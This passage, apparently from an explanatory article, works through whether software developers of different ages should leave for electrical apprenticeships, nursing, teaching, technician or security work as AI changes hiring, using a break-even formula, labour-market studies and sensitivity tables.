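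Many graduates would still clear the first threshold, but entry has become harder. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that by the first half of 2026 the number of workers under 30 in exposed occupations was down about 8 percent for each standard deviation increase in exposure since early 2023. Their unemployment rate had not risen, which fits a fall in entry better than a rise in job losses. A second or third year of searching is harder to justify, because each failed year is evidence that a graduate's chance is low.

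She can also apply for apprenticeships while she looks for software work. Applications cost little, and a place on a waiting list is worth having even if she later turns down the apprenticeship.

### An employed developer of 35

A 35-year-old who plans to work until 67 has 32 years left, and her T is about 3.5 years. Switching now makes financial sense only if she expects to leave software for good before mid-2030 and expects the trades to be closed to her by then.

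Current data don't support that expectation. The payroll records show that developers her age have kept their jobs. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that workers in jobs with high AI exposure and adoption have had more trouble finding new work since 2022, but that their rate of job loss has not risen much compared with other workers'. They also see recent signs that job-finding is recovering.

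If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, she could lose her job within a couple of years. But AI that capable would probably also lower fallback pay and reduce the number of years trade work lasts. If F is $40,000 and trade work lasts only 13 years, until about 2040, her T is roughly 2.1 years. She would still gain $72,790 a year by waiting if she could get a training place later.

She can use that gain to prepare. Suppose her household needs $75,000 of her pay each year and she expects to average $44,000 as an apprentice. Ignoring tax, she would need about $155,000 in savings to cover five years of training, equal to a little over two years of the pay gap. Those savings would let her retrain later if she had to, and would be just as useful if she never did.

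### A laid-off developer of 50

A 50-year-old developer who became an electrician and worked until 67 would earn about $112,000 more in total than he would on fallback pay. He would earn more than he would as an electrician in any job that paid over about $57,500 a year, or by staying a developer for more than 1.3 years, even if he went onto fallback pay afterwards. If he had to give up physical work and retire at 62, the gain from switching would fall to about $51,000.

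He should therefore look for work first. In the displaced workers survey, 72.9 percent of people aged 25 to 54 had found work again, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64. By the end of an apprenticeship he would be in the older group, with a new qualification but little experience.

Older workers in jobs exposed to AI face a growing risk of leaving work. *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* (Sanzenbacher, 2026) uses the household survey to estimate how many workers aged 55 and over stop working within a year. For computer programmers, the change associated with AI exposure raised the predicted rate from 8.7 to 11.1 percent. That is still lower than the rate for painters, one of the least exposed jobs, at 13.7 percent, and for maintenance and repair workers, at 13.4 percent. If those rates held for five years and nobody returned to work, 56 percent of the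 programmers would still be working, compared with 48 percent of the painters. The increase is too recent for Sanzenbacher to rule out other causes, such as cuts to government research.

Severance pay can give him more time to search, but a longer search won't necessarily find him a better-paid job. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which severance worth two months' earnings led to longer searches but no economically significant rise in wages. A limit of about six months would be sensible, after which he could consider options with shorter training than an apprenticeship.

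### Alternatives to the trades

An electrician's apprenticeship compares poorly on pay with several other ways out of software. The table uses the same formula with F at $50,980. The training costs are illustrative and assume the person already has a degree. The exposure ratings for teachers and technicians are rough judgements.

| Option | Median pay | Assumed training | AI exposure | T over 30 years |
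|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurse | $93,600 (May 2024) | 2 years unpaid, $50,000 in fees | Middling | 12.3 |
| Electrical or electronic technician | $78,190 | 2 years unpaid, $20,000 in fees | Middling | 7.5 |
| High school teacher | $64,580 (May 2024) | 1 year unpaid, $20,000 in fees | Middling to high | 3.8 |
| Electrician | $63,190 | 5 years, paid | Low to moderate | 3.2 |

Nursing comes out far ahead because the pay is higher and the training shorter. People with a degree in another subject can take an accelerated course, which usually lasts 12 to 18 months once they have completed any missing science classes. Demand is also strong for reasons unrelated to the AI boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections and Occupational Outlook Handbook News Release* (2026) projects that the two main healthcare groups will supply almost a third of all new jobs by 2035, and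 that the number of nurse practitioners, who need a further degree, will grow 41 percent. But nursing involves night shifts and lifting patients, which many developers would dislike. Nursing students also go without a wage for up to two years, unlike apprentices. The median developer still gains $42,380 for each year they wait, so even nursing is mainly a plan for later.

Teaching pays about the same as electrical work. Some states let people with a degree teach while they train, which removes most of the cost. A developer who teaches computing can use her old skills, although students' interest in the subject may fall with the job market.

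Looking after data centres or industrial control systems is a closer fit for developers. Control technicians work on the small computers that run pumps, production lines and cooling plants, so they need both programming and wiring skills. Revelio Labs' *AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026) lists data-centre technician among the five roles where the intake of career changers has grown fastest since 2023, and reports that advertisements for the role rose 28 percent over two years. *Workers Are Overlooking This $300K Career Path With 81K Job Openings* (Shibu, 2026) cites a Deloitte estimate that advertisements for all data-centre jobs rose 64 percent between 2023 and 2025. The Bureau projects that the industry which includes data-centre operators will add 120,400 jobs by 2035, growth of 25.1 percent. Technicians keep working after construction ends, so their jobs depend less on the building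 boom than electricians' jobs do.

Switching to another job in computing costs a developer the least money. Information security analysts earn a median of $129,180, only 5 percent less than developers, and a developer can often learn the work while keeping her job. Computer hardware engineers earn $161,740, though most developers would need an engineering degree to become one. Engineers who install software at a client's site or write software for machines usually count as developers in the statistics, so their pay isn't reported separately.

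All of these roles are exposed to AI. Manning and Aguirre give information security analysts an exposure score of 54 percent and web developers 64 percent, which puts both in the top quarter of occupations. Work close to customers or machines may be safer than these scores indicate because it depends on access and trust, but that is a guess about how companies will use AI.

### Common errors

The most obvious mistake is to compare median pay in one occupation with top pay in the other. Few electricians earn even half the $300,000 that the trade job in Angelo's headline pays, yet using that figure in the formula would imply that almost every developer should switch immediately. The pay gap between developers and electricians is also wider at the top than at the median.

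Other omissions can move the result in either direction. Each row below changes one assumption in the electrician calculation over thirty years.

| Change | T |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 years |
| A qualified electrician's benefits are worth $10,000 a year more than those of the other jobs | 6.1 years |
| Half of apprentices drop out after two years and go onto fallback pay | 1.4 years |
| Money received later is worth 3 percent less for each year of delay | 1.9 years |
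| Trade work ends after 13 years, followed by fallback pay | 0.7 years |

Benefits have a large effect on the comparison because an electrician earns only $12,210 a year more than the fallback pay. A union job with a good pension and health plan could be worth much more than its wage, and a developer who gives up company shares loses more than the official figures show.

The pay figures should also all come from the place where the person will live, since a national developer salary and a local plumber's wage aren't comparable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) publishes wages by state and metropolitan area. If a third of the difference went to taxes, the gain from waiting would fall from $72,790 to about $48,500 a year, which is still large.

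A subtler error is to treat the loss of one job as the end of a career. A developer who is out of work for six months and then finds another software job at 10 percent less pay has had a bad year, but hasn't reached the situation T describes.

### When to redo the calculation

A developer should recalculate if she loses her job, if her employer stops replacing people who leave her team, or if recruiters stop replying to colleagues with similar experience. She will probably notice these changes before they appear in national statistics.

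The most worrying change in the national figures would be a rise in job losses or a fall in hiring among experienced developers. Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles account for most of the recent rise in software postings, so a fall in senior postings would matter more to a 35-year-old developer than a fall in the total. For a graduate, a recovery in junior postings would be the more useful sign.

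The decision also depends on changes in the trades. If local apprenticeship programmes cut their intake several years in a row, the chance of being shut out rises and the gain from waiting becomes less certain. If contractors start paying for robots that can wire finished houses, fewer years of trade work remain, and the case for retraining weakens even for someone without a job.

The BLS will publish its next ten-year projections in 2027, and its next survey of displaced workers is due in January 2028. The survey will be more useful for estimating F because it records what people earned after they lost their jobs.
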